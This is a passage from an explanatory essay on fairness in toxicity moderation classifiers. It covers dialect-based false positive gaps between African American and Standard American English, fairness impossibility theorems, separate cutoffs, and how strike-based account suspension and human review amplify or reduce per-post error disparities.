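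This correctly explains why a gap exists, so a vendor with such a model can't answer complaints by telling customers to pick a better cutoff. No shared cutoff that flags a useful number of posts will remove the gap. Removing it requires better labels or retraining the model.

The size of the gap, however, depends on the cutoff. In the worked example of a score shift, raising the cutoff from 1 to 2.5 cut the number of extra wrongly flagged AAE posts from about 1,500 to about 165. The model is the same at both cutoffs, so the difference of about 1,335 posts comes from the operator's choice. The operator also decides what happens to a flagged post. Sending it to a moderator who knows the dialect harms its author less than deleting it.

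More than one party can be to blame for the same outcome. An operator who knows that a model scores AAE too high and still runs it at a low cutoff has chosen to accept extra false positives among AAE writers, even if someone else built the model.

### Would a good enough model make the choice trivial?

If a model separated harmful from harmless posts perfectly, some cutoff would produce no errors, and nobody would have to trade false positives against false negatives. Models are improving, so this trade-off might fade.

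Current classifiers still make enough errors for the choice of cutoff to matter, though it would matter less if errors were rarer. On Civil Comments, both Perspective and Amazon's service had an AUC of about 97%. At their error rates on that test, the forum would wrongly flag about 310 harmless posts a day and miss about 105 harmful ones using Perspective, or wrongly flag about 710 and miss about 40 using Amazon. The two models rank comments almost equally well, so most of the difference comes from where the cutoff is set. Perspective's cutoff is better for anyone who thinks a false flag is more than about a sixth as bad as a miss. A large platform would make many thousands of these errors a day.

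A model can also perform well on average but poorly on particular material. Perspective's AUC, for example, was 97% on Civil Comments but 83% on ToxiGen. If a model handles a dialect badly, choosing a cutoff would still involve a real trade-off for writers in that dialect, even after the choice had become nearly trivial for everyone else.

A model can be perfect only relative to a set of labels. Even if a score ranked every post correctly by Ding and colleagues' levels of severity, a site would still have to decide whether to allow mildly harmful posts. X permits consensual adult content if the user labels it, while some Reddit communities require posts suitable for a general audience. Their moderators could agree completely about what a picture shows and how explicit it is, and still set different limits on what they allow.

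## Equal cutoffs, equal false positive rates and separate cutoffs by dialect

An operator who has decided how to weigh false flags against misses still has to decide what it means to treat AAE and SAE writers equally. If the model scores AAE too high, a single cutoff will wrongly flag a larger share of harmless posts in AAE than in SAE, even though it is easy to run and sounds fair. The operator could aim for equal error rates instead, but might need separate cutoffs to get them. Statisticians, lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether that would be fairer.

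### What equal treatment could mean

Suppose that 5% of the posts in each dialect are harmful in the worked example of a pure score shift, where the cutoff is 1.5. The site could aim for any of three kinds of equality.

| Goal | What has to be equal across dialects | SAE | AAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same cutoff | The score at which the site acts | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Same FPR | The share of harmless posts that the site flags | 6.7% | 15.9% |
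| Same precision | The share of flagged posts that are harmful | 35% | 22% |

This site uses the same cutoff for everyone but meets neither of the other goals. Many papers call equal precision "predictive parity". They use "error rate balance" or "equalized odds" for a stricter version of the FPR goal, in which the false negative rates must also match.

### Why equal precision and equal error rates conflict

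Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, rearranged the definition of precision into an identity that holds for any classifier at any cutoff:

FPR = [π / (1 − π)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − FNR)

Here π is the group's base rate. If two groups have the same precision and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ.

Suppose a site receives 4,000 posts in each of two dialects, with a precision of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.3 in both. In a dialect where 5% of posts are harmful, the site catches 140 of the 200 harmful ones. A precision of 0.8 means one false flag for every four correct ones, so the site also flags 35 of the 3,800 harmless posts, a false positive rate of 0.9%. In a dialect where 10% are harmful, it catches 280 of 400 and wrongly flags 70 of 3,600, a false positive rate of 1.9%. The site can't close that gap without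 making precision or FNR unequal.

Chouldechova studied COMPAS, the tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS had labelled 44.9% of the Black defendants who were not rearrested as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of the white ones. Its developer replied that the high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups. In the Florida data that both sides used, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white ones were rearrested. Because these base rates differed, an equally accurate label had to produce unequal error rates of some kind.

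Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result that doesn't depend on a cutoff. Three conditions can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect: scores are calibrated within each group, the average score for harmless items is the same in both groups, and so is the average score for harmful items.

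A short calculation shows why. Let a be the average score of harmful posts and b the average score of harmless ones. With calibrated scores, a group's average score equals its base rate π, so π = πa + (1 − π)b, which rearranges to π(1 − a) = (1 − π)b. If a and b are the same for both groups, π must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect (a = 1 and b = 0). Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if these conditions nearly hold, base rates must be nearly equal or prediction nearly perfect.

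These theorems don't excuse every gap between dialects. In the worked example the base rates are equal, and raising the cutoff for AAE posts to 2.0 would give both dialects the same FPR, FNR and precision. An operator who calls the gap mathematically inevitable needs evidence that the base rates differ, and the usual datasets can't provide it. *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (Halevy, Harris and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in the collection of tweets from 2018, workers labelled 84% of the AAE tweets and 26% of the SAE tweets toxic. With those base rates, a precision of 0.9 and an FNR of 0.3, the identity gives false positive rates of 41% and 2.7%. That gap would come from how researchers searched for the tweets and how workers read them, even though it would look unavoidable.

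### The case for equal false positive rates

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed equalized odds and a weaker goal called equal opportunity, which applies only to people who deserve the good outcome. For example, borrowers who would repay should have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. In moderation, the good outcome is that a harmless post stays up, so equal opportunity means equal false positive rates across groups.

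One argument for equal error rates is that classifiers make mistakes because they are uncertain, and somebody has to bear the burden of those mistakes. With a single cutoff, most of that burden may fall on the people the model classifies with the least certainty. They can't improve the model, but the operator can, by collecting better data. Requiring equal error rates shifts the burden to the operator, who then has a reason to spend money on improving the model for the groups it handles badly.

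Hardt and colleagues estimated this cost for a lender using credit scores from about 300,000 people. The lender would earn 99.3% of the maximum profit with a single cutoff for all races, 92.8% under equal opportunity, and 80.2% under equalized odds. It could recover some of the lost profit by using scores that predicted better for minority borrowers.

The incentive works best when the operator also controls the model. A large platform can pay for better AAE labels, but a small forum that uses someone else's classifier can only pass complaints on to the developer.

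Equal FPR also has a simpler moral justification. A harmless post is harmless in any dialect, so its author seems entitled to the same protection from mistakes. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a group whose negative (harmless) cases receive higher scores although its members "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores". But the operator doesn't know which posts are harmless when it decides, so it has to act on probabilities.

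In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the law professor Deborah Hellman defends the use of error rates on different grounds. She argues that precision concerns what to believe, whereas fairness usually concerns what to do, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A juror who is 75% sure that a man threw a punch should acquit him in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil suit, because a wrongful conviction is worse than a wrongful award of damages. Equal precision therefore can't show that two groups were treated equally.

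But Hellman recommends comparing the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups, rather than requiring equal false positive rates. A difference in that ratio is a reason to suspect unfairness, such as biased data, but isn't unfair in itself. In the worked example, FPR divided by FNR is 0.22 for SAE and 1.0 for AAE, so the operator should look for a cause.

### The case against

Opponents of equal false positive rates hold that a system treats people alike when it requires the same strength of evidence before acting against any of them. Error rates can still differ between groups under that standard.

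*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), by the philosopher Brian Hedden, gives an example in which one cutoff produces different false positive rates in two groups with equal base rates. Everybody holds a coin stamped with its true chance of landing heads, and an algorithm predicts heads whenever that chance is above one half. It is hard to see how this could be unfair to anyone. There are 20 people in each of two rooms. In one room, 12 hold coins with a 75% chance of heads and 8 hold coins with a 12.5% chance. In the other, 10 hold 60% coins and 10 hold 40% coins. On average, ten coins land heads in each room, but the algorithm wrongly predicts heads for 3 of the 10 people whose coins land tails in the first room and 4 of 10 in the second. Precision also differs, at 75% and 60%.

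*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) attributes such gaps to what economists call infra-marginality. A site applies the same standard to everyone if posts at the margin, those that only just reach the cutoff, are equally likely to be harmful in each group. FPR depends instead on how risk is spread across all of a group's posts. If AAE writers began posting thousands of extra comments about the weather, all scoring near zero, their FPR would fall, although the site would treat every other post as before.

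Equalising false positive rates can also cause harm. In the Florida data, police later rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. Corbett-Davies and Goel suppose that the best policy is to detain anyone with at least a 25% risk. Equal false positive rates would then require a threshold of 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. Courts would detain more low-risk white defendants and release more high-risk Black defendants. If the victims of those released were mostly Black, both communities could be worse off.

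In *Fairness On The Ground*, Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021) at Facebook reach a similar working rule. They argue that if each kind of error is equally bad in two groups, the probability of harm at the cutoff, which they call the "implied threshold", should be equal too. In their invented medical example, a doctor treats any patient with more than a 20% chance of cancer. This rule misses 43% of cancers in men and 22% in women because the spread of risk differs between them, but it does the least total harm to each sex.

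The philosopher Robert Long goes further in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) and denies that equal FPR has anything to do with fairness in itself. He imagines a teacher grading two class sections. The first has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and the second has 10 that deserve an A and 20 that deserve a B. In both sections, 80% of the teacher's Bs are correct. The teacher gives 10 Bs in the first section, two of them wrong, so 2 of the 20 students who deserve an A don't get one. In the second section, the teacher gives 20 Bs, four of them wrong, so 4 of the 10 students who deserve an A don't get one.

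A deserving student who gets a B in the weaker section might complain that the risk there was 40% instead of 10%. Long replies with an argument in three premises:

1. A higher FPR gives members of a group no reason to wish that they had belonged to the other group.
2. If a difference gives them no such reason, they have no complaint of unfairness based on it.
3. If nobody has such a complaint, the difference isn't enough to make the procedure unfair to the group.

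The argument depends mostly on the premise that the student has no reason to want to switch sections. Long defends this premise by pointing out that a B has a 20% chance of being wrong in both sections. That figure alone may not persuade someone who already knows that the paper deserved an A. A better defence is that the teacher ignores the section when grading, so the same paper would have received the same B in the other section and the student would have gained nothing by switching.

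### When dialect shifts the scores

Under the invented shift, moving a post from AAE to SAE changes its score, unlike moving a student to another room. A harmless thought that would score 1.2 in SAE scores 1.7 in AAE, and the site flags it only in AAE. About 9 in every 100 harmless AAE posts are flagged but would not have been in SAE. The people who wrote them have a reason to wish they had used SAE, so Long's opening premise is false for them. In Hedden's example, this corresponds to the coins in one room carrying the wrong stamp.

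The shift also breaks the link between a shared cutoff and a shared standard. With a base rate of 5%, an SAE post that scores exactly 1.5 has a 12.5% chance of being harmful, while an AAE post with the same score has only a 5% chance. By the cost formula, the site is treating a false flag as one seventh as bad as a miss in SAE and one nineteenth as bad in AAE. It acts as though wrongly hiding an AAE post mattered little more than a third as much. (Equivalently, it acts as though missed abuse in AAE were 2.7 times as bad. Somebody might defend that, but nobody at the site decided it.)

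Opponents of equal false positive rates accept that a single cutoff can be unfair when the same score means different risks for different groups. Long gives a hypothetical in which a COMPAS score of 8 means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants and 60% for Black defendants, and concludes that detaining everyone with an 8 would be unfair to Black defendants. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022) notes more generally that miscalibration can turn one threshold into different effective thresholds for different groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel report a real case in which women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5, so a court using a single cutoff would detain women who posed less risk than men it released.

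Both camps therefore have grounds to reject a single cutoff if dialect shifts the scores. They disagree when a given score implies the same chance of harm in both dialects but the false positive rates still differ. An operator can check which case applies by having people label posts that score close to the cutoff and comparing the share that are harmful in each dialect. With about 220 posts per dialect, this check would detect a difference between 12.5% and 5% roughly four times in five at the usual 5% significance level. Bakalar and colleagues caution that such estimates are often poor, because abusive posts are rare and an operator may have to widen the band of scores to find enough posts.

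Mislabelled posts are a worse problem. If raters wrongly marked 8% of the harmless AAE posts in that sample as harmful, the measured share for AAE would rise from 5% to 12.6%, and the shift would no longer appear in the results. Corbett-Davies and Goel call biased labels perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning. Their objection to equal FPR depends on accurate risk estimates, and there is good reason to doubt those estimates for AAE, so the check requires raters who know the dialect.

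If the check finds no shift, a gap in FPR still supports a complaint, but a weaker one. Long allows that false positives can do extra damage when they are concentrated in one community, and friends who all keep losing harmless posts may leave the site together. That would make each false flag more harmful to AAE writers and justify a higher cutoff for them. The reason for the higher cutoff would be that harm, and the gap in rates would only be evidence of it.

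### Separate cutoffs in the worked example

Suppose the operator finds a gap in false positive rates and raises the cutoff for AAE posts to 2.0, leaving SAE posts at 1.5. The result depends on whether the model has a pure score shift or low separability in AAE. But AAE's false positive rate is the same in both cases, so the table has one column for it.

| Policy | FPR, SAE | FPR, AAE | FNR, SAE | FNR, AAE (shift) | FNR, AAE (low separability) |
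|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 for everyone | 6.7% | 15.9% | 30.9% | 15.9% | 50.0% |
| 1.5 for SAE, 2.0 for AAE | 6.7% | 6.7% | 30.9% | 30.9% | 69.1% |
| 2.0 for everyone | 2.3% | 6.7% | 50.0% | 30.9% | 69.1% |

If a score differs between groups only by a fixed amount (a pure shift), the groups share one ROC curve, and separate cutoffs can put them at the same point on it, which equalises both error rates exactly. Hardt and colleagues prove the general version of this result. With separate cutoffs, the site wrongly flags about 870 fewer posts for every 10,000 AAE posts, but misses about 75 additional harmful ones.

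Under low separability, the same change matches the false positive rates but raises the share of AAE abuse that the site misses from half to 69%. If much of the abuse written in AAE is aimed at other AAE speakers, some of the people the change was meant to help would see more of it. Bakalar and colleagues let the weight given to an error depend on both the author's group and the reader's. An operator who thinks AAE speakers already receive too much abuse has a reason to keep the AAE cutoff low, even though the false positive rates would then stay unequal.

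The site could also equalise false negative rates, but only by catching less abuse in SAE, because no AAE cutoff catches 69% of abuse with an FPR of 6.7%. Hardt and colleagues allow for randomised decisions in such cases, so the site could flag a random 36% of the SAE posts that score above about 0.89, which would give SAE an FPR of 6.7% and an FNR of 69%. This wouldn't directly help people who write in AAE, but they might benefit later if missing more abuse in SAE led the operator to pay for a better AAE model.

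With these numbers, an AAE cutoff of 2.0 equalizes FPR and also gives a post at the cutoff the same 12.5% chance of being harmful as in SAE, so supporters and opponents of equal FPR would recommend the same setting. They would disagree at a more lenient site with an SAE cutoff of 2.0, where equal FPR would require an AAE cutoff of 2.5 and an equal chance of harm at the cutoff would require 3.0. At 3.0, the site would flag 0.6% of harmless AAE posts, compared with 2.3% of harmless SAE posts, and would miss 93% of the abuse in AAE. Because the model performs so poorly on AAE, it rarely provides strong evidence that an AAE post is harmful, and a site that requires such evidence will act on very few of them.

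### Telling which dialect a post is in

*Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) points out that Hardt and colleagues' method assumes each item's group is known. A platform rarely knows a post's dialect, so it would have to estimate it with a model like Blodgett and colleagues' and choose a cutoff for that model too. Halevy and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.6 to count a tweet as AAE because 0.8 left them with too few tweets.

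Suppose a dialect model recognises 70% of AAE posts and mistakes 5% of SAE posts for AAE, and that these errors are unrelated to the toxicity scores. Under the pure shift, the FPR would then be 9.4% for AAE and 6.5% for SAE, shrinking the gap from 9.2 points to about 3. But on a site where 90% of posts are in SAE, 39% of the posts that got the higher cutoff would be SAE posts, and the site would miss half of the abuse in those SAE posts.

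In practice, the two models' errors are not independent. Posts that a dialect model fails to recognise as AAE probably contain few features of AAE, so the toxicity model may not overscore them by much, and the remaining gap could be smaller than this.

People also switch between varieties, sometimes within a sentence. If the site assigns a dialect to each post, the same writer's posts will face different cutoffs, and adding a single word can change which cutoff applies. If it assigns a dialect to each user, the AAE cutoff will also apply to the SAE posts of anyone labeled an AAE writer. The site would also be keeping something close to a list of its users' races, which many of them would reasonably object to. A gradual correction, which subtracts more from the score as the probability of AAE rises, would at least avoid the sudden change in cutoff.

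An abusive poster could imitate AAE to get the higher cutoff. If the imitation raised the toxicity score by half a point, as the shift does for real AAE, the poster would gain nothing. Imitation works only with features that the dialect model detects but that have little effect on the toxicity score. Harris and colleagues found that swear words raised scores far more than features such as habitual "be" did, so imitating AAE grammar might work. With an SAE cutoff of 1.5 and an AAE cutoff of 2.0, successful imitation would raise an abusive post's chance of escaping detection from 31% to 50%.

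### Race-based cutoffs in US law

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 makes it unlawful for US employers to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, or to "use different cutoff scores for" them, on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was responding to race-norming, the US Employment Service's practice of reporting applicants' aptitude test results as percentiles within their own racial group. It makes sense to ban both adjusted scores and separate cutoffs because, as Long notes, subtracting ten points from one group's scores has the same effect as raising its cutoff by ten.

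The ban applies to employment-related tests, so it doesn't cover a platform deciding which posts to hide. A company that scored job applicants' social media posts for toxicity would be much closer to being covered. A court would then have to decide whether a cutoff based on dialect counts as one based on race. Such a cutoff would help a white writer who used AAE but not a Black writer who used SAE. But Blodgett and colleagues' model learned to recognise AAE from census figures on race. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that legal definitions of a proxy tend to depend on intent, so the company's reason for choosing dialect would matter.

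Outside employment, the constitutional guarantee of equal protection limits government bodies, and courts are suspicious of any official decision that classifies people by race. Hellman argues that the law is less of a barrier than many engineers assume, because only some uses of race in an algorithm count as treating people differently by race. In Hellman's view, using race to decide which other facts to rely on does not count, for example if unstable housing predicts reoffending for white defendants but not for Black ones. Hellman wrote before the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious college admissions in 2023, and a cautious public agency would probably read the law more strictly now.

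Wisconsin corrects for sex by using separate risk tools for men and women. In 2016 its supreme court upheld this practice, reasoning that it made the scores more accurate, but did not rule on equal protection.

The moral worry behind the 1991 ban also applies to moderation, whatever the law permits. With separate cutoffs, a site can hide one of two posts with the same score because of its author's dialect. If the operator has good evidence that a 2.0 in AAE indicates the same chance of harm as a 1.5 in SAE, separate cutoffs hold both writers to one standard. Without that evidence, the operator is favouring one group on a guess.

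### Recalibrating, retraining or raising the cutoff for everyone

Separate cutoffs are a form of post-processing, which *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) distinguishes from changing a model's training data or its training objective. Recalibrating the scores for each dialect is another form and has nearly the same effect. An engineer would fit one curve that turns SAE scores into probabilities and another for AAE, and the site would flag anything above a 12.5% chance of harm. In the worked example, this reproduces the cutoffs of 1.5 and 2.0. The advantage of recalibration is that it starts from evidence about what the scores mean, and sites with different cutoffs can use the same table of probabilities. But it still requires knowing the dialect of every post, and like any rescaling, it can't fix a poor ranking.

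A site that doesn't want to guess anyone's dialect can raise the cutoff for everyone. A cutoff of 2.0 for all posts lowers AAE's false positive rate as much as separate cutoffs do, but it also lowers SAE's, so a gap of 4.4 points remains. On a site with 90,000 SAE posts, the higher cutoff would miss about 860 more harmful ones and wrongly flag about 3,770 fewer harmless ones. That is worthwhile for anyone who thinks a false flag is at least a quarter as bad as a miss. An operator who chose 1.5 after careful thought considers a false flag only one seventh as bad, and so should reject the change. But few cutoffs are chosen that carefully, and a site that has never examined its default might find that 2.0 suits it better.

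Fixing low separability requires a better model. Halevy and colleagues tried adding a second classifier for AAE, whose training data included a large collection of tweets by African American authors. A general classifier checks every tweet. If it flags one, a dialect model estimates whether the tweet is in AAE, and if so the second classifier makes the final decision. Because the second classifier runs only on flagged tweets, it can remove flags from AAE tweets but never add any. It can therefore lower AAE's FPR, as a higher cutoff would, but it can't catch abuse that the general classifier missed. It may be more accurate than a higher cutoff in which flags it removes.

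Halevy and colleagues report that this substantially reduced bias with little loss of accuracy, and that two existing methods of training away bias had left the problem in place. Their evidence on false positives is thin, because workers had labelled only 2.5% of the 502 AAE tweets in one test set as non-toxic. That is about 13 tweets, so misclassifying one more of them raises the measured FPR by about 8 percentage points. For that reason, they relied partly on comparing flag rates, which doesn't require labels. The specialist classifier was also trained on labels from the same workers, who had called 98% of the AAE tweets in that collection toxic.

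Hardt and colleagues advise operators to look for better data and features before adjusting cutoffs by group. For AAE, that means labels from people who know the dialect, which would improve a retrained model and show whether the current one has a shift to correct. A vendor or large platform can afford these labels, but a volunteer-run forum can't retrain a model it doesn't own. The forum would probably do better to raise its single cutoff and have someone who reads AAE review flagged posts than to run a dialect detector on its members.

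## From flagged posts to flagged users

The error rates so far have been per post, but most people write many posts, and each one could be falsely flagged. Many platforms also suspend accounts after a certain number of removals. A small difference between dialect groups in the false positive rate per post can then become a large difference in how often their users are suspended.

### Several cutoffs in a row

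A platform might warn the writer when a post gets a fairly low score, show the post to fewer people at a higher score, send it to a human reviewer at a still higher score, and delete it automatically near the top of the scale. A deletion may add a strike to the writer's account, and enough strikes lead to suspension. *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025) describes systems that use a detector's confidence to choose between mild enforcement, such as removing fake engagement, and taking down the account.

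In the worked example of a score shift, a platform that warns at a score of 1 and deletes at 2.5 wrongly warns AAE writers about twice as often per harmless post as SAE writers, and wrongly deletes their posts nearly four times as often. Reserving the harshest action for the highest scores makes it rarer for both groups but raises the ratio of AAE to SAE false positive rates for that action.

The milder actions can also harm users. *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups* (2022), a study of Twitter's abuse models, notes that creators can lose impressions and followers when their posts are shown to fewer people. A writer may never notice a demotion, and so never contest it.

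A disparity can enter before the classifier produces a score. Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, rebuilt a published classifier for TikTok videos in Vietnamese and English. It reads only 64 tokens (word fragments) of each video's text, so it read a smaller share of the text from Vietnamese videos than from English ones. This limit is also a cutoff that somebody chose, probably without considering language.

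### The strike calculation

Suppose two users each write 100 harmless posts. The platform wrongly flags 1% of harmless posts like the first user's and 2% of those like the second's, and it gives a strike for every flag. Assume for now that the mistakes are independent, so a flag on one post doesn't change the chance of a flag on the next.

The first user has a 0.99^100, or 37%, chance of getting through all 100 posts without a flag, and so a 63% chance of at least one. For the second user the chance of at least one is 87%. If the platform suspends anyone who collects m strikes, then for a user with n harmless posts and a false positive rate of f,

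P(suspension) = 1 − Σ C(n, k) f^k (1 − f)^(n−k), summed over k from 0 to m − 1

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k posts out of n. For three strikes, this means subtracting the chances of zero, one and two flags from 1:

- First user: 1 − (0.366 + 0.370 + 0.185) = 7.9%
- Second user: 1 − (0.133 + 0.271 + 0.273) = 32.3%

The twofold gap per post becomes a fourfold gap per user. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) analyses a rule of the same form, in which a screening system flags anyone who matches a suspicious profile on at least m of k indicators.

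The gap in suspension risk between the two groups depends on how much users post. Suspension takes three false flags, each twice as likely for one group, so the ratio of the two risks approaches 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 when false flags are rare. The ratio is about 7.6 for users who write only ten posts, though both risks are below 0.1%. The platform would suspend almost everyone who writes 1,000 posts, at either false positive rate.

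Even a low error rate per post can affect most active users. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of all content posted on Facebook and Instagram. If the rate were exactly 0.1% and mistakes were independent, someone who posted 1,000 items would have a 63% chance of losing at least one by mistake.

Extra harmless posts lower a user's FPR, a weakness that Bakalar and colleagues point out too. Counting strikes per user also avoids this problem. If a user adds 900 birthday greetings to 100 riskier posts, their FPR falls to about a tenth of what it was, but they get as many strikes as before.

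### When mistakes fall on the same people

When dialect affects a classifier's scores, it is a poor assumption that errors are independent across a user's posts. Someone whose usual vocabulary raises the scores will probably keep using it, while another AAE writer may rarely use those words.

Suppose the average FPR for AAE writers stays at 2%, but four fifths of them have a rate of 1% and the other fifth 6%. The table gives the share of users who collect at least a given number of strikes over 100 harmless posts.

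| Strikes | Everyone at 1% | Everyone at 2% | Average of 2%, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 63.4% | 86.7% | 70.7% |
| 3 or more | 7.9% | 32.3% | 25.2% |
| 5 or more | 0.3% | 5.1% | 14.7% |

Clustering slightly lowers the number of wrongful suspensions under a three-strike rule, because the worst-affected users collect more strikes than it takes to suspend them. It nearly triples the number under a five-strike rule. The platform would suspend 94% of the worst-affected fifth of users at three strikes and 72% at five. A more lenient rule therefore protects these users much less than the simple calculation suggests, and an operator who knows only the average FPR can't tell that this group exists.

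*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposes a measure of such clustering when several systems judge the same people. It divides the observed share of people whom every system fails by the expected share. A platform could calculate a similar ratio for strikes, which in the five-strike row is 14.7 to 5.1, or 2.9.

Repeated classifier mistakes about one user can also look like persistent bad behaviour. When TikTok changed its penalties, *Supporting creators with an updated account enforcement system* (de Bailliencourt, 2023) reported that over 75% of repeat violators kept breaking rules in the same policy category. TikTok now bans accounts that reach a threshold within a single policy or product feature. Most of those users may well be repeat offenders, but a classifier that kept misreading one person's dialect would produce the same pattern and push that person towards a ban.

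Mistakes can also cluster in time. Meta reported in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that a bug more than doubled false positives for a very brief period in late 2025. According to Meta's *Counting strikes*, the company may count several posts removed at once as a single strike, which is one protection against such bursts.

### Strike counts and expiry dates

The number of strikes that triggers a penalty is a cutoff on a person's record, and somebody has to choose it, as with the cutoff on a score. In the worked example with independent mistakes, raising the cutoff from three strikes to five cuts the chance of wrongful suspension from 7.9% to 0.3% for the first user and from 32.3% to 5.1% for the second. The gap in percentage points shrinks, but the ratio grows from 4 to about 15, as also happens when a score cutoff rises. Raising the number of strikes also gives real abusers more chances.

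Meta made this choice openly in 2023, when it moved Facebook's main restrictions to the seventh strike for most violations. Bickert (2023), in *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System*, cited Meta's own mistakes as part of the reason. Bickert also reported that nearly 80% of users with few strikes did not break the rules again within 60 days, and took this to mean that most people respond well to a warning. Later that year, Meta issued no strikes for some removals.

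Another possible explanation is that users who never broke a rule would also mostly avoid a second flag. Someone who writes 100 posts a year writes about 16 in 60 days, and their chance of no further flag is 85% at an FPR of 1% and 72% at an FPR of 2%. The 80% figure can't distinguish people who learned from people Meta flagged by mistake, but it supports lenient early penalties in both cases.

Meta's *Restricting accounts* sets out Facebook's current penalties, which run from a warning at the first strike to a one-day block on posting at the seventh and a 30-day block at the tenth. Meta's *Disabling accounts*, however, lists 30-day blocks or account removal as possible after five strikes. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, criticised this contradiction in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (June 2026). At a false positive rate of 2%, a user with 100 harmless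 posts has about a 1 in 20 chance of reaching five strikes and a 1 in 30,000 chance of reaching ten.

Instagram users can't make even that estimate, because Meta doesn't publish the number of strikes at which it disables an account. Meta told the Board that it never temporarily suspends Instagram accounts for violations and only stops them from broadcasting live, which accounts with 1,000 followers or fewer can't do anyway.

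Expiry dates limit how many posts can count towards a penalty. Strikes last a year at Meta and 90 days at TikTok and YouTube. If the two users in the worked example each spread their 100 posts evenly over a year, and the platform resets their strikes every quarter, their chances of suspension under a three-strike rule fall from 7.9% to 0.8% and from 32.3% to 5.2%. (A rolling 90-day window would give somewhat higher figures, since three strikes can straddle two quarters.) A user who writes all 100 posts within one quarter gets no benefit, so a short expiry period protects people who post occasionally more than those who post often.

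Warnings and courses also affect how many flags lead to removal. YouTube normally gives a warning before the first of three strikes, so a channel usually has to be flagged four times before YouTube may remove it. With 100 harmless posts inside the period, the probability of at least four flags is 1.8% at the lower FPR and 14.1% at the higher one. Meta lets users erase a first strike by completing a short exercise, which helps those whose posts were harmless, although they have to take a lesson about a rule they didn't break. Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* reports that millions have removed strikes this way.

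### Human review as a second stage

If a person checks each flagged post before the platform removes it, then

final FPR = model's FPR × share of false flags that reviewers confirm

Suppose a model flags 5% of harmless SAE posts and 10% of harmless AAE posts, and reviewers wrongly confirm one in five of the false flags on SAE posts. The final FPR for SAE is then 1%, and the chance of suspension in the three-strike example is 7.9%. For AAE, both figures depend on how well reviewers understand the dialect.

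| False flags on AAE posts that reviewers confirm | Final FPR, AAE | Chance of suspension |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 7.9% |
| 20% | 2% | 32.3% |
| 40% | 4% | 76.8% |

Reviewers who know AAE well can cancel the model's bias, while reviewers who share that bias can widen the gap in false positive rates between dialect groups. Reviewers also clear some posts that are abusive. If the model flags 80% of harmful posts and reviewers confirm 90% of those, the platform catches 72%.

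Reviewers may repeat the model's mistakes for several reasons. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, points out that a second review shares the platform's policy, training and tooling with the system it checks. Reviewers may also hold the same mistaken beliefs about AAE as the people who labelled the training data. Police officers checking a face match suggested by software run a similar risk of agreeing with an error. Adding a second reviewer helps only if the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each independently confirms 20% of false flags, requiring both to agree cuts the share confirmed to 4%, but if both learned the same misreading, it stays near 20%.

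Removal decisions also depend on who reviews the posts. In *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026), participants judged identical comments. The predicted probability of asking for removal was 0.39 for Asian participants and 0.35 for Black participants, both higher than for white participants. A more diverse team might therefore remove more posts overall. These averages cover comments in general, so they don't predict how often a reviewer who speaks AAE would clear a harmless AAE post.

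The volume of harmless posts also makes moderation harder. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) reports on 540,000 tweets from one day in 2022, labeled by trained native speakers. About 0.29% were hateful, and no cutoff on any of the classifiers gave both high precision and high recall. However, about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores, so the researchers recommend using scores to decide which posts people review first.

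Those figures imply that only about 45 of every 1,000 tweets in the top 3.2% are hateful. If reviewers wrongly confirmed just 5% of the other 955, they would remove 48 tweets by mistake, which is more than the number of hateful ones. Tonneau and colleagues' human annotators agreed only moderately, so 5% is not an especially pessimistic assumption.

Platforms act on many posts before a reviewer sees them. According to the trade site Global Dating Insights, TikTok acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review, and later checks confirmed 97.6% of those automated decisions. Meta put its precision for all removals at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was wrong.

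### Appeals and the mistakes that remain

When a platform removes a post automatically, an appeal may bring the first human review. If the appeal succeeds, Meta restores the post and cancels the strike. A practitioner interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) argued that a good appeals process is essential when automated mistakes may be systematically biased.

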